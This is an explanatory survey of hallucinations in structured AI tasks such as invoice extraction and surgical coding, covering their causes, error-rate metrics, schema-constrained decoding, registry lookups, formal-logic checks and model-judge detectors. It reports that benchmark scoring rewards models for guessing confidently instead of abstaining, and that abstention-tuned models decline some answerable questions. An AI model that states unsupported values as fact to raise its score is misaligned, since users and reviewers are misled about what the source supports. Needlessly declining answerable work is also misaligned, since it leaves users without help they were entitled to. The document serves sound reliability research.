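# Catching and correcting persistent AI hallucinations in structured tasks: automatic guardrails and user review

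## What hallucinations are in structured tasks, and how their detection is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, after training on a very large body of writing. Businesses and public bodies use such models for clerical work as well as conversation. A model may read an invoice and fill in the payment record, assign billing codes to a doctor's notes, pull figures out of an annual report or draft a list of references. These are structured tasks, meaning their output has set fields or a set form. In these tasks, models sometimes write values that look exactly like correct ones although nothing supports them. Such values are usually called hallucinations. Critics such as the computer scientist Mary Shaw dislike the word because it treats a software error as an event in a mind.

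A hallucination here is any model output stated as fact that is false or that the given source does not support. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) separates these faults into failures of faithfulness, where the output is inconsistent with its source whether or not it is true, and failures of factuality, where the output is false about the world whatever the source contains. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses the common labels for the two kinds of faithfulness failure: "intrinsic" for contradicting the source and "extrinsic" for adding content that the source cannot verify. But in *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the model's training data, and some unsupported additions count as "intrinsic". Because the labels vary between papers, the plain terms "contradiction",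 "addition" and "falsehood about the world" are safer here.

All of these can turn up on one form. Suppose an invoice lists three drills at £80 each, a total of £240, payment within 30 days, and 5% off for payment within 10 days. It shows no purchase-order number. A model reads it and fills in the buyer's payment record:

| Field | Value the model wrote | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 420 | Contradicts the invoice, which gives 240 |
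| Purchase order | PO-7719 | Adds a number that appears nowhere on the invoice |
| Currency code | GBR | False about the world: the standard code for sterling is GBP, and the invoice prints only a £ sign |
| Payment terms | 30 days | Leaves out the discount for early payment |

The total, the purchase-order number and the currency code are all hallucinations. Comparing the output with the invoice reveals the wrong total, and checking a list of valid codes reveals the invalid currency code. The purchase-order number is harder to check, and *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that detecting additions often requires outside knowledge. The invoice is enough to show that PO-7719 is unsupported, which makes it a hallucination even if it happens to be correct. Only the buyer's own order book can show whether it is wrong.

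The payment terms, "30 days", are true and supported by the invoice, but incomplete. An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, counts omissions as hallucinations. Its example is a summary of meningitis treatment that includes the antibiotic but leaves out the steroid that should accompany it. Such an omission can do as much harm as an invented dose. The narrower definition, which excludes omissions, is still more useful for measurement, because checking whether the source supports each entry on the form won't reveal a problem with "30 days". Finding omissions requires starting from the source and working out what the form should have included.

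### Why models go on producing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offers an influential explanation of hallucinations. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), later appeared in *Nature*. Half of the explanation is statistical, about what a model can learn from text, and the other half is about incentives.

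The statistical half starts from an easier job than writing, namely judging whether a statement is valid. Picture a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a judge in this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. For a model that answers without a prompt, the exact bound is

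error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text that those statements make up. Ordinary training on text tends to keep δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So wherever a model cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, it must also write invalid ones.

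Judging fails on rare facts. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern links a stranger's name to a birthday, so a model cannot work out a date that was missing from its training text. To estimate how many such facts are missing, the proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample approximates the probability of encountering something not in the sample. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a model that has had only that training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which come to roughly two percentage points with 100 million training examples, leaving a minimum error rate near 18%, less δ. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these recur constantly in the training text.

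On forms, purchase-order numbers and case numbers are arbitrary one-off facts of this type, so a model that has to supply one without a source faces the same problem as in the birthday example. The misread total is a different kind of error, because the right answer was in the prompt and rarity in the training text has little to do with it. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a model that fits the task badly. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, counts letters reliably. The rare-fact bound predicts few errors in citations, because publications are mentioned repeatedly, yet invented references are a well-known problem. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues concede this and suggest that the way a neural network stores titles may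 be the cause.

The proof also raises a question about what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, has no notion of truth. It treats as fact whatever the source documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper partly addresses this by assuming that the training text is free of errors. Under that assumption, a false statement cannot have support in the text, so the bound covers both meanings of "error": falsehood and absence from the source documents. Real training text contains many errors, which should raise the error rate, according to the paper.

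The incentive to guess comes after the initial training, when developers adjust a model and compare it with its rivals. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and a blank has none, so guessing always gives a better expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of their paper for general readers, shows the effect with two of the company's models, both since superseded, on a set of factual questions called SimpleQA. The older o4-mini scored higher on accuracy alone, with 24% of its answers right, 75% wrong and 1% of questions declined. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%.

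In an experiment added in the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and withheld the answer when the same model judged its two attempts inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A developer judging by accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Because the experiment changed the scoring but not the models' training, it shows that the incentive to guess exists but not how much of any model's error rate it causes.

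None of this proves that a working system must hallucinate. The bound applies to base models, which have been trained on text but not yet adjusted further. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates: it has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. The ACM Queue article argues that hallucinations cannot be eliminated, but its argument is about how language models work, and the system Kalai and colleagues describe hardly relies on one. In practice, it matters whether a form-filling system can abstain when the answer is missing, either by leaving the field blank or by passing the case to a person. A compulsory field with no "unknown" option removes that choice.

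Encouraging models to abstain can also make them decline questions they could have answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of 50 items on three older OpenAI models. With a design built around abstention, the models answered when they should have abstained in 0 to 4% of cases, but two of the three also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Looking things up also helps, but the pressure to guess remains when a search finds nothing, and searching doesn't correct a misreading of a document already in the prompt.

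### Two senses of persistence

Kalai and colleagues use "persist" to mean that successive generations of models still produce hallucinations. For someone running a form-filling system, the word has two more specific senses.

One is recurrence, which means the error comes back when the model repeats the task. Recurrence is a matter of degree. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (the true date is in autumn). *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls such arbitrary, inconsistent answers confabulations, and comparing the attempts exposes them. Comparison fails on a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that has the same meaning in every repeated sample.

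In the other sense, a hallucination persists by surviving after the model produces it. PO-7719 has the right format, so the software accepts it, a clerk approves the payment, and the number enters the ledger. Any person or program that later consults the ledger will find support for the number there. ACM Queue describes the same mechanism in chains of AI agents, where one agent's invented detail becomes the next one's input. Recurrence and survival don't always occur together. A model may write GBR on every invoice and a check against a list of codes may stop it every time, while a number invented once may stay in the accounts for years.

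Guardrails and end-user monitoring can both stop an error before it reaches the ledger. A guardrail is software that checks or constrains a model's output before anyone uses it, and can block the output, flag it or send it back. In end-user monitoring, the people who use the outputs check, correct and report them. The term also covers the tools that support this work.

People disagree about where to put the effort, and there are four main views. Some favor fixed rules, such as a list of valid currency codes or a test that the lines of an invoice add up to its total. Others favor a detector, a second model or a statistical score that estimates whether an output is hallucinated, because no list of rules covers every unsupported value. A third group favors user review because users have information the software lacks, such as whether anyone ordered the drills. A fourth would stop the model from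 writing certain fields at all, and have ordinary software copy the purchase-order number from the order book or leave the field empty.

### How to measure a check

Comparing these views takes a few quantities. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of actual errors that a check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. The residual error rate is the share of final outputs still wrong after all checks and corrections. For a single layer of checking it follows from a short formula:

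r = h(1 − dc)

Here r is the residual error rate, h the error rate before checking, d the detection rate and c the share of detected errors that are then corrected. The product dc is the share of all errors that are both detected and corrected, and the rest remain.

If 50 of 1,000 fields are wrong, h is 5%. A check that finds 80% of the errors catches 40, and correction succeeds on 90% of those, or 36. That leaves 14 errors, of which the check missed ten and flagged four that were not fixed. The formula gives the same result: 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.014, or 1.4% of fields.

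If the same check has a false alarm rate of 5%, it also flags about 48 of the 950 correct fields. The reviewer then sees 88 flagged fields, of which 40 are wrong, so precision is about 45%. Precision falls further as the model improves. If only 10 fields in 1,000 were wrong, the same check would raise 8 justified flags and about 50 false ones, so roughly one flag in seven would be right.

The formula also assumes that checking introduces no new errors. If the reviewer wrongly changes one in ten of the 48 fields that were already correct, that adds about five errors and raises the remaining total from 14 to about 19.

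A detection rate depends on the mix of errors. If 40 of the 50 wrong fields were misread totals and 10 were invented order numbers, a check that caught every misread total but no invented order numbers would also score 80%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the related point that the definition of hallucination shapes what a benchmark measures, so it pairs a benchmark that measures errors against a supplied source with others that have no such source.

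When a system may leave fields blank, its error rate also depends on the denominator. gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of all questions, which is about 54% of the questions it answered. A report of the residual error rate therefore needs to include the share of fields left blank, because a system could reach zero errors by filling in nothing.

Detection time is the time between when an error is made and when it is found. It can be milliseconds for software and months for a published document. The formula doesn't include detection time, so an invented order number can count as detected whether a rule stops it before the record is saved or an auditor finds it six months after payment. A residual error rate therefore holds only for a stated moment, such as when the payment goes out.

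## The case for checking outputs with fixed rules

Fixed rules can stop an error before it reaches the ledger. They give the same result for the same input every time, however many invoices they check, and each result comes with a reason that anyone can verify, such as "GBR is not on the list of currency codes". A lookup also doesn't rely on the model that made the error, whereas running that model again may repeat the error and a similar model may share it. On this view, anything a program can look up or compute should not be left to another model or to a clerk's attention.

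Exact checks can also change which systems appear to work. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026), which proposes a method for comparing form-filling software, cites work by Gurram on the requests that models send to other programs. In that work, checking the requests against fixed rules could overturn rankings made by a model acting as judge, and it exposed correctly formatted requests with wrong contents.

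Fixed rules are consistent, but that also means a rule with a gap will miss the same errors every time. People can also easily mistake a guarantee about an output's form for a guarantee about its content, so it helps to know exactly what each kind of rule covers.

### Controlling the form

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token. Constrained decoding limits that choice so the finished output fits a schema, which specifies the required fields and the type of value each may hold.

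OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the procedure with a schema for JSON, a common text format that labels each value with a field name. The schema has one field, "value", which must hold a number. Software first compiles it into a grammar, a set of rules defining which strings are valid. After each token, the software works out from the grammar which tokens could come next. An opening brace is valid at the start, for instance, but not once the model has written the brace and the letters "val". The software then masks the invalid tokens, which means setting their probability to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. In the notation of *GrammarRL* (2026), simplified:

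new probability of a valid token = its old probability ÷ total old probability of all valid tokens

Suppose each currency code is one token, and a model filling in the currency field on the drills invoice gives GBR a probability of 60%, GBP 30% and EUR 10%. The schema permits only real currency codes, so the mask removes GBR from the codes the model can write. The probability of GBP rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75%, and that of EUR rises to 25%.

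In OpenAI's own tests with complicated schemas, a model trained to follow them succeeded 93% of the time, and constraining its decoding to the schema raised this to 100%. The output can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers the decoding procedure but not whether the output finishes or whether its meaning is correct.

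For the payment record, a schema might require a number for the total, "PO-" and four digits for the purchase order, and a listed code for the currency. This output satisfies it:

`{"total": 420, "purchase_order": "PO-7719", "currency": "GBP"}`

The JSON is valid and every field has the right type, but the total should be 240 and the order number appears nowhere on the invoice. The schema may have caused the second error, because it gives the model no way to report a missing number. OpenAI's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, says the model must return every field, but developers can allow "null", an explicit blank, as a value. It also warns that when the input is unrelated to the schema, the model will still try to follow the schema and can hallucinate as a result.

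Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested whether outputs that fit a schema are also correct. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the output with a checked answer. On 5,000 text records, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs fitted the schema, but only 82.5% of its values were right and 48.6% of its records were entirely right. In one meeting transcript, the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35", an error that a schema check would not catch.

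The scoring was strict, so some of these errors would be harmless in practice. "United States" counted as wrong where the expected answer was "American", and correct list items counted as wrong if they were in the wrong order. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and the company behind the benchmark has a model in the ranking. Still, a changed age range is a real error, and checking the schema alone would miss all errors of this kind.

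Masking can also turn a visible error into a hidden one. The mask checks only whether the text so far could lead to a valid output, not how likely the model was to write the rest. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows this with five-digit strings of zeros and ones. Its grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, making 17 in all. A model that rates all strings as equally likely should produce each valid string 1 time in 17. Under masking, it starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then allows only zeros, so it writes 00000 half the time.

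The same thing could happen with an invoice in Swiss francs. Suppose the model is about to write SFR, an informal abbreviation, instead of the official code, CHF. If it writes one letter at a time and the only listed code starting with S is SEK, the mask turns Swiss francs into Swedish kronor. Without the mask, the model would have written SFR, and a simple lookup would have rejected it. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes another cause of the same problem: compulsory brackets and field names make the model write text it would rarely produce otherwise, which leads to unlikely continuations.

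It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* cites measurements by Ray in which strict schemas produced more valid outputs but also more answers that were valid and wrong. Singh and colleagues found little effect either way when they turned on schema enforcement for three models reading 115 meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, mostly because their scoring gives zero to any output that breaks the schema. Among outputs that fit the schema, accuracy changed by less than one point for each model.

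An alternative is to let the model write freely and check the output afterwards. Guardrails AI, a software package that Dong, Mu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safeguarding large language models*, works this way. The developer specifies the required structure and types, and the software checks the output against them. If it finds an error, it sends the model a corrective prompt and checks the new output. Retrying carries a risk similar to that of masking, because a model told that its code doesn't exist may replace it with one that exists but is wrong. Logging the rejected value at least lets a reviewer see that the field was in doubt.

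### Checking the content

Checking content means comparing a value with something outside the output, usually the source document. If the model must supply a quotation with each value, a program can test whether the quotation appears word for word in that document.

*Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* (Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol that combines this test with constrained decoding. It describes a search of three health systems' records for patients who may have an undiagnosed connective tissue disorder. A model will mark each relevant phrase in the doctor's note, and a program will discard any phrase that isn't an exact part of that note. Constrained decoding will limit the labels attached to each phrase, such as whether the condition is present, absent or hypothetical. The study has no results yet, and Arvan and colleagues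 expect performance figures in early 2027.

Some errors can still pass both checks in their design. For example, if a note reads "no joint hypermobility", a model could mark the words "joint hypermobility" and label the condition "present". This output would pass because the phrase is in the note and the label is on the list. Arvan and colleagues classify such a mistake as "modeling error" and report it separately from hallucination. Under the definition used here, it is a hallucination because it contradicts the source.

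*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports on a project that collects facts about plants and animals and used exact matching to check 5.4 million quotations. It matched 90.1% of them. Some of the others were genuine, but the pipeline had not stored their source material where the program looked. Excluding those raised the match rate to 93.5%.

Other mismatches come from punctuation. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of answers to veterinary questions, exact matching accepted 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro but 80% of those from GPT-5.4 and 42% of those from Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with an ellipsis, and a looser match accepted 93% of its excerpts. Most of the excerpts that failed to match differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases, according to a model that was right on 89% of a labelled sample. Exact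 matching therefore raises many false alarms, and how many depends on how the model quotes.

Looser matching reduces those alarms, but someone has to choose a threshold. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) scored the similarity between each piece of evidence and its source from 0 to 100. With the same model, requiring a score of 80 flagged 7.7% of the evidence as hallucinated, and requiring 70 flagged 6.1%.

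Loose matching is particularly risky for numbers. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether research papers are original, scores how closely a quotation matches its source with a ratio: twice the count of tokens that match, divided by the combined length of the two passages in tokens. If a ten-word quotation gives 420 instead of 240 but is otherwise accurate, nine words match and the ratio is 2 × 9 ÷ 20, or 0.9, even though the only figure in the quotation is wrong. Matching words loosely and digits exactly would be safer.

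Even an exact quotation may not support the value beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 synthetic clinical questions and required a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but a second model judged only 37.1% to be fully supported by their quotations. Most of the rest had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. The model had mostly quoted too little rather than invented the claim, but a program that only matches quotations to the source can't distinguish these errors.

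#### Looking values up in a registry

Many fields hold identifiers, and a list of the valid ones usually exists. If the list is short, the schema can include it. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 listed values per schema, which is enough for currencies but too few for a large medical catalogue. For longer lists, a program looks up the value after the model has written it. This lookup also works for publications and for software packages, whose names models sometimes invent repeatedly.

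Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, show how much such a lookup could catch. German hospitals bill for surgery using codes from an official catalogue. Lehmann and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write the codes for 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, a type of brain tumor, at one hospital in Leipzig. They ran every report in five set-ups that differed in the material supplied with it, which included example phrases from 50 other reports in some set-ups. After reviewing each report, they compared GPT-5's answers with the hospital's final coding.

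| Material given to GPT-5 | Reports coded correctly, of 100 | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue | 44 | 51 |
| Coding rules for this surgery | 79 | 8 |
| Example phrases with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| All of these | 86 | 6 |

Lehmann and colleagues divide the hallucinations into codes that don't exist and real codes that don't fit the operation. The five set-ups averaged 18.8 nonexistent codes and 15.6 misapplied ones per 100 reports, or 94 and 78 in 500 outputs. A catalogue lookup would flag all 94 nonexistent codes but none of the misapplied ones, which do have entries. It would therefore detect 94 of the 172 hallucinated codes, or 55%.

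A lookup looks less effective when measured by outputs instead of codes. The nonexistent codes were concentrated in 6.2% of outputs (about 31 of the 500), at roughly three per output, while misapplied codes were spread across 13% (about 65). Adding up the figures for each set-up gives 91 outputs with at least one hallucinated code. A lookup would have flagged only about a third of these and missed the other 60 or so, whose codes look normal.

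These detection rates were calculated, not measured, because Lehmann and colleagues did not run a lookup. Their study covers one model, one hospital and one kind of surgery, and the mix of errors could differ elsewhere. The paper's figures for the first two set-ups are also inconsistent, with 44 of 100 reports given as correctly coded and 66 as wrongly coded. The results suggest that a list of valid codes is not enough to choose the right one. Supplying the catalogue halved the hallucinations but left the number of correctly coded reports at 44, whereas rules about when to use each code raised it to 79.

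A lookup can also reject a correct value if the registry is incomplete or the matching is too strict. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a program that searches for the references models produce and classes some as invented. A second model with web search rechecked 75 of those and found that 8 were real. If that recheck was accurate, the program's precision was about 89%.

A lookup can catch more errors when the registry holds details as well as names. A buyer's order book lists the supplier and amount for each order, so a program can check that PO-7719 exists and that it is an order for drills from this supplier at £240. An order number taken from another purchase would then fail the check. The procedure catalogue does not record what happened in a particular operation, so a program cannot use it for this kind of check.

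#### Ranges, arithmetic and tolerances

Some checks don't need a registry. A range check rejects a payment term of 3,000 days or a date in the wrong century. An arithmetic check rejects a total of £420 for three drills at £80 each. But it tests only whether the figures agree with each other. If the model misread the price as £140, the wrong record would pass because 3 × 140 = 420. Comparing each figure with the source would catch the misread price.

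Checks on rounded figures need a tolerance, which is the maximum difference that the program accepts. For example, if a company's three divisions each earn £1.4 million, a report rounded to the nearest million shows them as 1, 1 and 1, but shows the true total of 4.2 million as 4. An exact check would flag this correct table, while a tolerance of one million would accept it. That tolerance would also accept a total misread as 3 or 2, so it should be no wider than the rounding requires. Programs can compare figures between the stages of a longer process in the same way, to see whether any have changed.

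### Translating policy into formal logic

Organizations also have rules written in ordinary prose, such as who qualifies for leave or when a customer can change a ticket. Automated Reasoning checks, a product from Amazon's cloud division AWS, test a model's answers against such rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the product's general release. The system splits a policy document into small units, translates each into formal logic and combines them into one set of rules and variables, which the customer can review and edit. It also translates each answer the model produces. According to DevPath's training course page *Automated reasoning checks*, several language models translate the answer independently, and their level of agreement sets a confidence score. A program then compares the translated answer with the rules.

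Checking outputs with formal logic is attractive because it gives a definite verdict. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* argues that using one probabilistic system to validate another can't provide the formal guarantee that regulated industries need. But language models are still used to translate the text into logic, so the guarantee covers only the steps after translation and holds only if the translation is correct.

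An example from AWS shows how translating a policy into logic could go wrong. An airline requires customers to email changes to the spelling of a name within 24 hours of buying the ticket. The correct translation is "if a change is valid, then the customer emailed it within 24 hours", and an answer that accepts a change after 30 hours contradicts it. Suppose the translation is instead "if the customer emailed a change within 24 hours, then it is valid". This reversed rule doesn't cover later changes, so the check applies it correctly and still finds no contradiction in the wrong answer. Having the airline review the rules may catch the reversal, but then the check depends on a person's attention, which it was meant to avoid.

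AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) claims "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". This is the company's own figure, it is a maximum, and it doesn't measure how often the checks catch wrong answers. A check that approved every answer would recognize all the correct ones without catching a single error. Some policies also can't be translated exactly into fixed rules. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), although it promotes the product, concedes that automated reasoning can't handle ambiguous situations and doesn't suit subjective decisions.

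### Meaning, omissions and redesigned tasks

Critics of fixed rules object that the errors these rules miss are often the ones that matter most. The misapplied surgical codes were real codes, and the mislabelled "joint hypermobility" was a real phrase, so someone has to understand the report or the note to see that either is wrong. Omissions such as the missing early-payment discount are even harder to catch, because every value on the form can pass the checks.

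Defenders of rules can accept all this and reply that the designer of a task decides how much of its output a program can check. An invoice form could have a separate field for early-payment discounts, with "none" as an option. A program could then search the invoice for a percentage sign or the word "discount", and flag the record if it finds either one but the field is marked "none". In the Leipzig study, missing or wrong codes for neuromonitoring, the tracking of nerve function during surgery, were among the more common mistakes. A program could flag any operation report that contains the term but has no matching code. Such searches find only omissions that someone anticipated, though, and this one would wrongly flag a report containing the phrase "no neuromonitoring".

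Redesign can also change how a system handles missing evidence. When the model judges that an earlier paper undermines a claim of originality, *OpenNovelty* automatically downgrades that judgment if it can't match the supporting quotation to the paper. This guards against invented quotations, though the model can still misread a genuine one.

The system in *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about research papers by returning only passages copied from those papers, so it can't invent sentences. It can still choose the wrong passage, and a text match can't catch that error because whether a passage answers the question depends on its meaning. On a test set marked by researchers, the best model scored 53.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of relevant words it selected with the share of its selected words that were relevant. The strongest general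 language model tested scored 48.7.

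## The case for checking outputs with a second model or a statistical score

Errors of meaning are hard to list in advance because they can take almost any form. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency department visits. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The two models' errors included follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged, abnormal scans reported as normal, and omitted symptoms.

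A summary can include an invented appointment and still have every required field, a real department and a plausible date. A rule will catch this error only if someone thought to compare appointments with the hospital's bookings, and the next error may be of a different kind. A person who compares the summary with the doctor's notes can catch both, but at two minutes a record, 1,000 records take about 33 hours. Supporters of detectors conclude that checking at scale requires software that processes the meaning of the text. A detector that is less accurate than a careful reader can still help by ranking records by risk, so that reviewers can start with those most likely to be wrong.

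Kalai and colleagues proved a bound that suggests checking an output is easier than writing one, which is a reason to use one language model to check another even though this looks circular. On the drills invoice, the model has to pick the total out of all the figures, whereas a checker only has to decide whether the invoice supports "the total is £420". Both could still misread an ambiguous layout, so a detector's value depends on how often it fails on the same records as the model it checks.

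Most detectors produce a risk score, and someone has to choose the cutoff for flagging an output. A lower cutoff catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a cutoff, researchers use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct output. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC doesn't show how many errors a detector will catch at a false alarm rate the user can accept, so detection rates at a stated false alarm rate are more useful when available.

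### Groundedness checkers

A groundedness checker compares an output with its source one claim at a time. It first splits the output into short true-or-false statements, so the fields of the payment record become "the total is £420", "the purchase-order number is PO-7719" and so on. A model then scores how likely it is that the source entails each claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. The invoice entails neither of these two claims. The software flags any claim that scores below a cutoff.

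This test can also catch errors that exact matching misses, such as the mislabelled "joint hypermobility", because the doctor's note does not entail that the patient has the condition.

Some detectors skip the splitting. LettuceDetect, for instance, processes the source and the output together and marks the unsupported words in one pass. It was trained on responses in which people had marked such words.

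Omissions such as the missing discount remain a problem. To find them, a checker would have to split the invoice into claims and test whether the form covers each one. It would also need a way to tell which claims belong on the form, or it would flag irrelevant ones such as the supplier's slogan.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model instructed to look for errors in an output, usually with the source provided. It returns a verdict, often with reasons, and software turns the verdict into a flag. Developers can change what the judge checks by rewriting the instruction, for example to include omissions. A judge can also assess an answer that has no source, but it then depends on what it learned in training.

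*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) tested judges that had no source to check answers against. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, uses real conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023, whereas many benchmarks get their errors by telling a model to write a plausible wrong answer. The researchers selected 400 English conversations, each with two questions and two answers, and left out topics that mainly involved writing stories or code.

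Three annotators independently labelled the answers in 200 of the conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. One annotator then labelled the other 200 alone. Agreement among the three was moderate (kappa 0.591, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. The rate reached 60% both in conversations about mathematics and numbers and in those about dates.

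Ren and colleagues then had six open-weight models judge each answer, without any examples to learn from. Gemma-3-27B had the highest detection rate, 72.1%, and Mistral-7B the lowest, 27.9%. Gemma's precision was 53.9%, which implies about 155 false alarms among the 549 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 28%. If it had the same detection and false alarm rates on 1,000 form fields, 50 of them wrong, it would flag about 304 fields for a reviewer, of which only 36 would be wrong. Qwen-3-32B was more balanced, with a detection rate of 64.5% and a precision of 63.3%.

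Ren and colleagues tried three combinations of judge models that voted on each answer, and none beat the best single model on any measure. They suggest that the models tend to make the same mistakes, which would weaken the case for checking outputs with a second model.

The 72% detection rate does not estimate how well a judge would do on forms, though. The judges had no source to consult, so their task was harder than comparing a record with an invoice. They were also open models of at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the leading models of 2026. Of the 251 errors, 85 were answers that conflicted with the user's request but were not necessarily false, such as a general introduction to amphetamine in reply to a question about how to make it. The annotators agreed only moderately, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

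Judges are a poor substitute for a lookup where a good registry exists. In a study described by Artsi and colleagues, Bischof and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three established systems for checking drug interactions, using real patients' medication lists. The standard method identified 280 clinically relevant potential interactions and GPT-4 identified 80. GPT-4 also gave varying answers when the researchers repeated the same query. A newer model might do better, but the argument for judges is strongest for errors that no database covers.

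### Comparing repeated answers

Sampling methods run the same task several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measure how much the answers differ. A model with no basis for a value will often write a different one each time. These methods need neither a source nor labelled examples.

The simplest comparison counts words. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a set of detection methods, pools the words of the repeated answers with those of the answer under test and estimates the probability of each word as

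p = (count of the word + 1) ÷ (total words + number of distinct words)

A word that seldom appears in the pool gets a low probability and so a high risk score. The module also adds the probabilities of words with very similar vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. This helps with synonyms, but on a form it could hide an error if the vectors for "240" and "420" were close enough.

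Semantic entropy compares meanings instead of words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, established the method, which three of them had introduced in an earlier conference paper. The software samples several answers, ten in most of their tests, and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong in one group, or cluster, if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The entropy is then

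H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over the clusters and p(c) is the probability of cluster c. The simplest version uses the share of samples in each cluster as its probability and needs nothing but the answers themselves. Other versions use the probabilities that the model gave to its words.

Suppose a model reads the drills invoice ten times and gives the total as 240 six times, 420 three times and 140 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats,

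H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

If all ten answers agree, they form one cluster with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten different answers give the highest possible entropy for ten samples, ln 10, or about 2.30.

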